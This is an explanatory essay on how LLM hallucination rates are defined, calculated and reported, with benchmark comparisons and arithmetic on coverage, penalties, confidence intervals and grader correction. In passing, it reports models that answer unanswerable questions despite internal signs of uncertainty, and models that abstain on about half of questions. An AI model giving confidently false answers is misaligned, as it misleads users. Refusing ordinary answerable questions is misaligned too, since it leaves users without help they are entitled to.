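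Kalai and colleagues are right about the logic, but their database example is not very reassuring, because the database avoids errors by answering only a fixed list of questions. People pay for language models because they answer questions nobody listed in advance. To do that without error, a model has to detect which of its own answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work on a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

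A separate argument comes from the theory of computation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answer and the single correct answer given by a "ground truth" function. They then use diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one column and all possible questions along the top, and write in each model's answers. Now define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. With three models and numerical answers, adding 1 each time is enough:

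| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Truth, as defined | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training does not help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its answers.

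The proof is sound, but its "truth" is a function built to contradict the models, so it has no bearing on whether a model can learn the birthdays of real people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for errors on problems a model is capable of computing, which presumably include most of the errors users meet. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a system that gets outside information from a database or a search engine. Their result matters more in practice for very hard computations. The number of steps needed to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet grows as 2ⁿ, so a model limited to far fewer steps must fail once n is large enough.

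Some versions of the argument count abstention as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that the model can't generate. Any sentence it produces contradicts the request, and the paper treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Refusing may be a failure in that sense, but "I can't do that" is true, so it isn't confidently false output.

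The most direct reply to Xu and colleagues is that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with whole numbers in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. If 0 has a probability of one half and each later number is half as likely as the one before, the numbers from 50 upwards form an infinite set that almost never comes up. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even though the set of questions that cause one remains infinite. They conclude that when a real product hallucinates too often, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

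But their proof offers little practical help. It relies on an algorithm that memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. The algorithm works once the data covers nearly every question short enough to be likely, but the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the data requirement can be huge and don't recommend the algorithm. They also assume that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

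A calibrated base model will make errors about facts that follow no pattern and are missing from its training text, and no computable model can match every conceivable truth function. Neither result sets a minimum error rate for a finished product that can search for information and decline to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from such results, along with flaws in data and evaluation, that hallucination is intrinsic to these models rather than a temporary engineering problem. The case for telling customers and investors about errors doesn't depend on settling this, because current products make them.

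### Evidence from inside the models

Better scoring could achieve little if a model had no internal sign that it was about to guess. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign in ten models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi). The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers used three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no definitive answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and others need several documents, one of which is missing.

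Nguyen and colleagues read each model's raw token scores just before the first token of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin favours answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In random pairs with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and benchmarks. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

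To find which parts of a model produce the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates open in one run and shut in another. They call the components whose gates resisted the push the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention tended to be in later layers, and their effect was often too weak to reverse the earlier layers' push towards answering.

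When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions. Amplifying the abstention components even a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones. Yet when the researchers removed the answering components, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of decisions switching from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switching the other way. These components apparently also help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

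Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity to decide when the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the margin alone, but still wrong in nearly one decision in five. It also reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions.

The results fit the view that training rewards guessing, since the models had usable information about their own limits and often answered anyway. They don't confirm that view, because the study didn't trace how the circuit developed during training. The study also covered only questions that the available material doesn't answer. Giving the wrong year for a well-documented battle is a different kind of mistake, and the study didn't test whether it involves the same circuit.

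### Residual error

Since a model can avoid all errors by never answering, an error rate means little without the share of questions that the system attempts. It also depends on what people ask and on what stands between the model and the user. Residual error can therefore be defined as

r(U, S, c) = F / N.

- U is the stated use: the kinds of question that users ask, in the proportions in which they ask them.
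- S is the system: a particular model with a particular set of safeguards, such as search, automatic checks or human review.
- c is the coverage, the share of questions that the system attempts.
- N is the number of questions in a representative sample from U.
- F is the number of those questions for which confidently false output reaches the user.

The total here is all questions, including those on which the system abstains. At zero coverage, r is zero and the product is useless.

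GPT-5-mini's error rate depends heavily on coverage, the share of questions it attempts. In the ordinary SimpleQA test, it attempted 36.8% of the questions and got 20.8% of the total wrong. Kalai and colleagues ran the test again with an added instruction to make its best guess, because only right answers would earn credit. It then attempted 98.5% of the questions and got 76.7% of the total wrong, while its right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If every wrong answer counts as confidently false, that one instruction raised the model's residual error from 21% to 77% on the same questions.

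Neither figure would apply to a shop that uses the model to answer questions about its returns policy. Many SimpleQA questions are obscure, and the shop could give the model the policy to read. The residual error might be far lower, but the shop would have to test its own system on its customers' questions to find out. If it later replaced the model or stopped having staff review the replies, it would have to test again.

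## How a hallucination rate is calculated

To calculate a hallucination rate, an evaluator asks a model N questions with known answers. A grader then sorts the replies into C correct answers, W wrong answers and A abstentions, so that C + W + A = N. At least three different fractions are called the "hallucination rate", and one can be twice as large as another for the same replies.

### Sorting the replies

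How borderline replies are graded affects every later figure. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA and its grading rules. One example asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" is an abstention. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is graded wrong, because any contradiction of the reference answer counts, even a hedged one. W on SimpleQA therefore includes some hedged errors, which are not confidently false output.

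*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision, counts a hedged reply as an abstention if it offers several candidates without choosing one. The reply "Either Weghorst or van Dijk, I'm not sure" would therefore move from wrong (W) to abstained (A), even though the model hasn't changed.

Some tests use more than three grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds "partially correct" for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds "unknown" for cases where the grader can't tell whether the reply matches the reference. In their test of short answers, Bang and colleagues let the grader call an answer "unverifiable" but count it as a hallucination, reasoning that every question in the test has an answer.

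### Three rates from one set of replies

In OpenAI's 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

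| Rate | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions, W / (C + W + A) | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers over attempts, W / (C + W) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly, W / (W + A) | 99% | 33% |

A company selling the newer model could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on how it calculates the rate. The older model's rate is about three times as high by the calculations that give 26% and 33%, but only 1.4 times as high by the one that gives 54%.

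The rate over all questions is the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. OpenAI's post calls this the rate of hallucination, and the definition of residual error also uses this total. The rate over attempts is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. Bang and colleagues use this rate, which matters most to a user deciding whether to trust an answer. The rate over questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't give a correct one. Jackson and colleagues use this version and include partially correct answers in the total.

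Coverage connects the first two rates:

W / N = coverage × (W / attempts).

The error rate over all questions is the coverage (the share of questions the model answers) multiplied by the error rate among answered questions. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, this is 0.48 × 0.54 = 0.26. A reader who has the coverage and either error rate can work out the other rate, but a reader who has only one error rate can't.

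Comparisons between models can change greatly depending on whether the rate is calculated over attempted answers or over all questions. Bang and colleagues tested some older models on short questions. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 83% of them, and 48% of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o declined only 4%, and 45% of its answers were wrong. Their rates over attempted answers are similar, but over all questions Llama's works out at 8% and GPT-4o's at 43%. Llama gave far fewer false answers, but it also got only 9% of the questions right, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

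A developer can improve any of these rates without making the model more knowledgeable. More abstention lowers the rate over all questions, and answering only the easiest questions lowers the rate over attempts. The third rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2. It gave false answers to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 80%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of only 50%, although it gave more than five times as many false answers. The third rate measures willingness to admit ignorance, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are false.

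### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Evaluators who want a single score often combine accuracy with accuracy over attempts. The F-score, which both Wei and colleagues and *The FACTS Leaderboard* report, is the harmonic mean of the two and simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + C + W).

One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. Attempting therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half the model's current F-score. The newer OpenAI model has an F-score of about 30%, so it would gain by answering any question on which it had more than a 15% chance of being right, which means the F-score still rewards a lot of guessing.

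A penalty for wrong answers lets the evaluator choose the threshold. In the version that Kalai and colleagues propose, the evaluator picks a confidence threshold t and scores each reply as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- an abstention earns 0;
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

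Answering scores better on average than abstaining if p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero, where p is the model's confidence in its answer. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise.

A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula; the version in *Nature* gives 3.) At a threshold of zero, wrong answers carry no penalty and the score is plain accuracy.

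| Threshold t | Penalty | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only if each wrong answer deducts less than 2/49 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. At a threshold of 50% or more, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both models. Always abstaining also scores well on Jackson and colleagues' index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so is equivalent to a 50% threshold. They note that a model that did this would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. A penalty score therefore also needs to be reported with coverage.

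The scores in the table are a little unfair to the models because the questions did not mention any penalty. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. When they tried this on four leading models in February 2026, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the two-answer safeguard all four still scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%. The safeguard had lowered every model's accuracy in the ordinary test, but here it raised every model's score at every threshold. At a threshold of 50%, for example, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's average from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question.

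An open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told the stakes. Users rarely state the stakes, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a score under an open rubric may not predict how often the model misleads them in ordinary use.

### Errors per claim and errors per response

A short answer makes one claim, but a report or a biography may make dozens. An evaluator can then count false claims or count responses that contain at least one. If each claim has a probability q of being false, independently of the others, a response with k claims contains at least one error with probability

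1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a response with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one error. With 100 claims, the chance is about 63%. A product that gets 99% of claims right can therefore still make an error in nearly one response in five.

Independence between errors is a strong assumption, because a model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get several facts wrong in the same response. If 1% of claims are wrong and each response contains 20 claims, the average is 0.2 errors per response, regardless of how the errors are distributed. If no response had more than one error, 20% of responses would contain an error. If every claim was wrong in each response that had an error, only 1% would. The per-response rate can be anywhere between these limits, so an evaluator should count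 the responses that contain errors rather than calculate the rate from the per-claim rate.

A chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 gives error rates per claim and per response for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims on average, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Most of the gap between 29% and 4.8% is probably because the lower figure counts only major errors, although errors clustering in the same responses would also reduce it. A reader who took 4.8% as the share of responses with any error could greatly underestimate that share.

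The hallucination rate also depends on how evaluators combine results from different responses. Suppose one response makes two claims, one of them false, and another makes 48 claims, also with one false. Pooling the claims gives 2 errors in 50, or 4%, which is the chance that a claim picked at random is false. Averaging the two responses' own rates, 50% and about 2%, gives 26%. The average is higher because it gives the short response as much weight as the long one.

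### Splitting and checking a long answer

Bang and colleagues' test of long answers uses an automatic per-claim count. A language model first sets aside the replies that decline to answer. Another model then splits each remaining reply into claims that can be checked one at a time. In their example, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese empress becomes three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square.

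To gather evidence, the software next picks out names in the question, finds Wikipedia pages with those names in their titles, and cuts the pages into passages of 256 tokens. It keeps the five passages most similar to the claim, and a language model checks whether they support it. The share of supported claims, averaged over the questions, is the precision. Because a model could get a high precision by writing one safe sentence, Bang and colleagues also compare the number of supported claims with a target of 32.

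Each step can introduce errors. The original sentence about the flag also said that the design was smaller than on another flag. None of the three claims includes this, so a mistake about size would not be counted. The search can also miss the right passage and make a true claim look unsupported. One minus the precision is therefore the share of claims that the software could not confirm, which may be higher than the share that are false.

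*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks facts chosen in advance, so it doesn't need to split the answer. A typical question asks for an overview of the actor Robin Williams in about 200 words, including his occupation, place of birth and children. The software first compares the whole reply with a description of the person, to catch replies about someone or something else. It then checks the three requested facts. The paper reports a separate rate for each kind of failure. The first check agreed with human judgment 79% of the time and the second 88%.

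This method is easier to automate, but it doesn't count false statements outside the three chosen facts. It also marks a fact as incorrect if the reply leaves it out. An omission may be unhelpful, but it isn't confidently false output, so a company that used this rule would have to separate omissions from false statements before publishing an error rate.

### How precise is the rate?

A test uses a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

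p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the resulting confidence intervals would contain the true rate. The newer OpenAI model's rate of 26% on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions has an interval of about 24.7% to 27.3%.

Small tests are much less precise. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, reports that o3 hallucinated in its answers to 10 of 15 questions, or 67%. The formula above is unreliable for so few questions, so this report uses the Wilson interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the observed count. For o3, it runs from 42% to 85%. Grok 4, one of the best models on this measure, hallucinated in 6 answers, or 40%, with an interval of 20% to 64%. The gap between the two models could easily be due to chance.

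Errors tend to cluster within responses, so a test of 1,000 claims from 50 responses may be little more precise than a test of 50 separate items. The evaluator should therefore calculate the confidence interval from the variation between responses.

These intervals don't account for differences in how people run the test. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA comparison for the *Nature* paper, they found that GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% in OpenAI's post. The questions were the same, and the gap is four times the margin of error. The likely cause is a difference in the model's version, its settings or the grader. A second laboratory's figure can therefore fall well outside the first one's interval even if neither made a mistake.

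### When a test finds no errors

The ordinary formula breaks down when a test finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. An evaluator can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making such a clean result implausible. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

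since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three": a test with no errors in n checks supports only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0% for two OpenAI models on 50 questions. The models were instructed to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and a separate check could block weakly supported answers. By the rule of three, zero errors on 50 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The system abstained on 41 of the questions, mostly correctly, because Hintsanen had designed 40 of the 50 to require abstention. It answered only nine, and zero errors in nine answers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 28% when the system does answer. Hintsanen describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

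Verifying a very low hallucination rate requires a very large test. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, the kind of figure that the medical software company Pieces Technologies advertised, an evaluator would need about 300,000 checks with no errors. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 checks. The checks must be independent, so repeating the same few thousand questions would not be enough.

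The grader would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged even 3% of true answers, it would raise about 9,000 false alarms in 300,000 checks, and people would have to examine every one. Any errors it missed would be left out of the count.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

At ordinary error rates, an evaluator can correct for an imperfect grader without rechecking every answer. The correction needs two numbers: s, the share of false answers that the grader catches, and g, the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. If the true error rate is r, the grader flags a share

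f = s × r + g × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (f − g) / (s − g).

If a grader flags 5% of all answers, including 90% of the false answers and 3% of the true ones, the actual hallucination rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 23 are false, and the grader flags about 21 of them. It also flags about 29 of the 977 true answers, so more than half of its 50 flags are false alarms.

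Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the grader in the example, the uncorrected figure is too high if the true rate is below 23% and too low if it is above, so correction would widen the measured gap between good and bad products.

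To estimate s and g, people have to label a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. This sample adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in the confidence interval. In the example, suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers, and the evaluators estimate s and g from 200 false answers and 200 true ones. Their formula then gives an interval around 2.3% that runs from zero to about 5%. Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty about g. With 2,000 true answers instead of 200, the interval shrinks to roughly 1.3% to 3.3%. For a product that is usually right, evaluators should therefore spend most of their labelling effort on true answers.

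The correction divides by s − g, so it becomes unstable if the grader is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this difference, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags true and false answers equally often. The grader in the example has a J of 0.87, but real ones can be far worse. When Mistral Large graded two small models' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

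Because of the gap between those two figures, reusing one measurement of a grader's reliability for every model can also reverse a comparison between models. Companies may do this because human labels are expensive. Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology questions, where the corrected figures ranked the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence. A company that wants to report that its new model makes fewer errors than the old one should therefore check the grader on samples from both.

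Published tests rarely report enough information to make the correction. Bang and colleagues report that their grader was 95.6% accurate at judging correctness, but s and g can't be calculated from a single accuracy figure. If only 2% of answers were false, a grader that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two, which is reassuring, though they say they made no formal study of the grader.

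The correction also doesn't help if the reference answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, and for others reputable sources disagree. Even a perfect model could therefore appear to be wrong up to about 3% of the time, which makes SimpleQA unsuitable for confirming very low error rates.

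### Choices that no formula settles

A hallucination rate depends on which questions are asked. SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Jackson and colleagues also filtered their questions for difficulty. Hard questions help distinguish strong models, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Suppose a product is wrong on 1% of routine questions and 30% of specialist ones. Its overall rate is 3.9% if a tenth of the questions are specialist and 15.5% if half are. A company can therefore lower its published rate considerably by testing on easier questions than its customers ask, and nobody could detect this from the rate alone.

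The formulas also count all errors equally. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. An evaluator could weight each error, but the weights would depend on judgments about harm, and an average could still obscure one dangerous error among a hundred trivial ones. OpenAI's category of "major" errors is simpler, but someone must still decide which errors are major, and a company has an interest in defining the category narrowly.

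Product settings also affect the rate, as they did when GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident and give it no tools. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic are for models that could browse the web, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

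## What current tests find, and why their numbers disagree

Published error rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 range from about 1% of the individual claims in ordinary ChatGPT replies to 52% of hard trivia questions. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since releasing it in August 2025, but its many published figures show how much an error rate depends on the test.

### Closed-book tests

In a closed-book test the model has no documents and no search, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. SimpleQA Verified is a closed-book test that Google researchers made by cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and questions with doubtful reference answers. A language model grades the short replies. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, got 72% right. Most of its other replies were probably false, since it hardly ever declined to answer when Kalai and colleagues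 gave it the original SimpleQA. The questions are public, so a developer's training text may include them, by design or by accident, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorised answers.

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the company keeps most of the questions private. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This ranking counts only right answers, not false ones.

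AA-Omniscience also has a hallucination rate, which leaves right answers out of the total. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Earlier that year, Aigazine reported a rate of about 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which got about half the questions right. The last two rows below are calculated from the published figures.

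| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of all questions | about 50% | at least 45% |
| False answers, of questions not answered correctly | about 89% | 4.2% |
| False answers, of all questions | about 45% | at most 2.3% |
| False answers, of attempts | about 47% | at most 4.9% |

If these figures are right, GPT-5.4 gave false answers about twenty times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon, although the two may have had similar factual knowledge. Someone who asked Gemini 4 Carbon these questions would get a false answer at most 2.3% of the time, and very often no answer. Voss writes that it hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which is an easy misreading of the rate.

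Both figures warrant caution because they come from small news sites and may be from different versions of the test. Voss also describes Gemini 4 Carbon as unreleased, so customers may get a different version. If the result is right, Google has changed its models' behaviour a great deal, since Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 1% of SimpleQA questions. A change that large is possible, because developers can train models to abstain, but a second tester should confirm it.

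KGHaluBench generates new questions for every run to counter memorised answers. It picks random subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and tests models on three facts about each. Robertson and colleagues gave 25 models ten runs of 150 questions each. The newest models in their results date from August 2025, so the scores are out of date, but one comparison explains much about every other test.

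Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the right subject in 38.8% of their replies. Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and described something else on the remaining 30.0%. Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described something else on 58.7%. By this measure the two models had equally broad knowledge, but Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often because it rarely abstained. The gap is smaller when counting only the questions each model attempted, with Llama hallucinating on 44% and Gemma on 60%.

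"Equal knowledge" is an inference. Llama may have declined some questions that it could have answered, so its score may understate its knowledge. But the wider pattern supports Robertson and colleagues' interpretation, because among models that described the right subject about equally often, those that abstained more hallucinated less. The researchers also report that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would annoy most customers.

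KGHaluBench's main score gives one point for abstaining and up to three for a full answer, so a model likely to get two facts right and one wrong still scores higher by answering. Its random Wikidata entries are probably more obscure than the subjects people usually ask about, and Wikidata covers non-English subjects poorly.

### Tests with supplied documents

A grounded test gives a model a document and checks whether the model's reply is faithful to it. The best-known example is the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells document-search software. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and a classifier that Vectara trained for this checks each summary for statements that the article doesn't support. The leaderboard reports the share of summaries that fail.

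Until late 2025 Vectara tested models on short news articles, and GPT-5's rate was about 1.4%. Vectara then switched to more than 7,700 articles, many of them much longer, from fields including law, medicine and finance, and GPT-5's rate was more than 10%. The model and the task were the same, so a company that quoted the older figure for a tool that reads contracts would have badly misled its customers about the tool's reliability.

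Both figures measure faithfulness to the article, not truth. A model could get a perfect score by copying sentences from the article, even if it left out the most important point, because the classifier checks only what the summary contains.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has four parts: a grounded test with documents of up to about 32,000 tokens, closed-book questions, questions that need a web search, and questions about images. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 68.8%, scoring 69% on the grounded test, 76% on closed-book questions, 84% with search and 46% on images. On the grounded test, for example, a reply that is faithful to the document still fails if it doesn't properly address the request, so the average doesn't mean that the model hallucinated in 31% of its replies. The search and closed-book tests used different questions, so the gap between their scores doesn't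 measure the benefit of search.

Developers make a similar distinction in their own tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which concern the material the model receives. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that system card, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, including resisting false premises and holding to an answer when a user pushed back.

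### Long answers, checked claim by claim

Short questions miss errors in which a model gets the subject right but a detail wrong. Robertson and colleagues count these errors separately from replies about the wrong subject. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted replies were about the wrong subject, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. The share of requested facts that were wrong or missing fell less, from about 52% to about 27%.

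About 41% of these stronger models' replies on the right subject had all three facts right, about 40% had one wrong or missing, and another 19% had two or three wrong or missing. Overall, the models got roughly 73% of the individual facts right. A reader who knows the subject a little would recognise most of a reply with one wrong fact as correct, and could easily trust the wrong fact too. Robertson and colleagues call this a false sense of reliability. Their count includes omissions, so the share of replies containing a falsehood must be lower.

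OpenAI tests medical answers with HealthBench, which awards points for meeting criteria rather than counting falsehoods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before this adjustment. The score is useful for comparing models, but it can't be converted into an error rate, because an answer can lose points for omissions as well as errors.

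The same scores also show that developers can make mistakes when running tests. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September, after finding that it had set up the tests incorrectly.

### Samples of real user traffic

A developer can avoid the problem of artificial questions by testing its models on questions its users ask. OpenAI began publishing error rates from such tests with GPT-5. For GPT-5.2, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access graded the answers. Aigazine gives the results for three generations of OpenAI's reasoning models.

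| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than the model it replaced, so a newer model isn't always more accurate. GPT-5's two error rates also moved in opposite directions between OpenAI's original chart and the later comparison. The original rates were 4.5% per claim and 4.8% per response. In the later comparison, the rate per claim is a quarter as high, but the rate per response is 50% higher. A real change in the model would normally move both rates in the same direction. The likelier explanations are a different sample of conversations or a different grader, perhaps one that splits replies into more claims or counts more errors as major.

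These are still the most relevant figures that any developer has published for its own product, because they come closest to measuring the errors users see. Their main weakness is that outsiders can't reproduce them. OpenAI chooses the sample, runs the grader and decides which errors are major, and it can't publish its users' conversations.

In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured how often the new model's reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains when the models did little reasoning before answering. It also warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations are especially error-prone cases. OpenAI's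 *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the GPT-6.1 Terra model, lists these flagged cases as its only hallucination test.

Flagged conversations are useful as hard examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a model makes errors. Users flag only the errors they notice, so the sample misses the falsehoods nobody noticed, which are arguably the most harmful kind. The comparison may also favour new models. Some errors happen by chance, and a model that made one may well answer correctly if asked again. If some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, the test includes questions chosen because Sol got them wrong, and even an equally unreliable successor would tend to look better.

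Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests, including the internal hallucination benchmark. OpenAI also stated in its launch post that each score was "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. If a company picks the best setting separately for each test, its table of results may describe performance that customers can't get from any single setting.

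Anthropic's cards also report progress from one model to the next. Anthropic calls hallucination "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6 in the summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 card. That phrase gives the direction of change, but a customer deciding how many answers to check needs the rate.

### False reports about the model's own work

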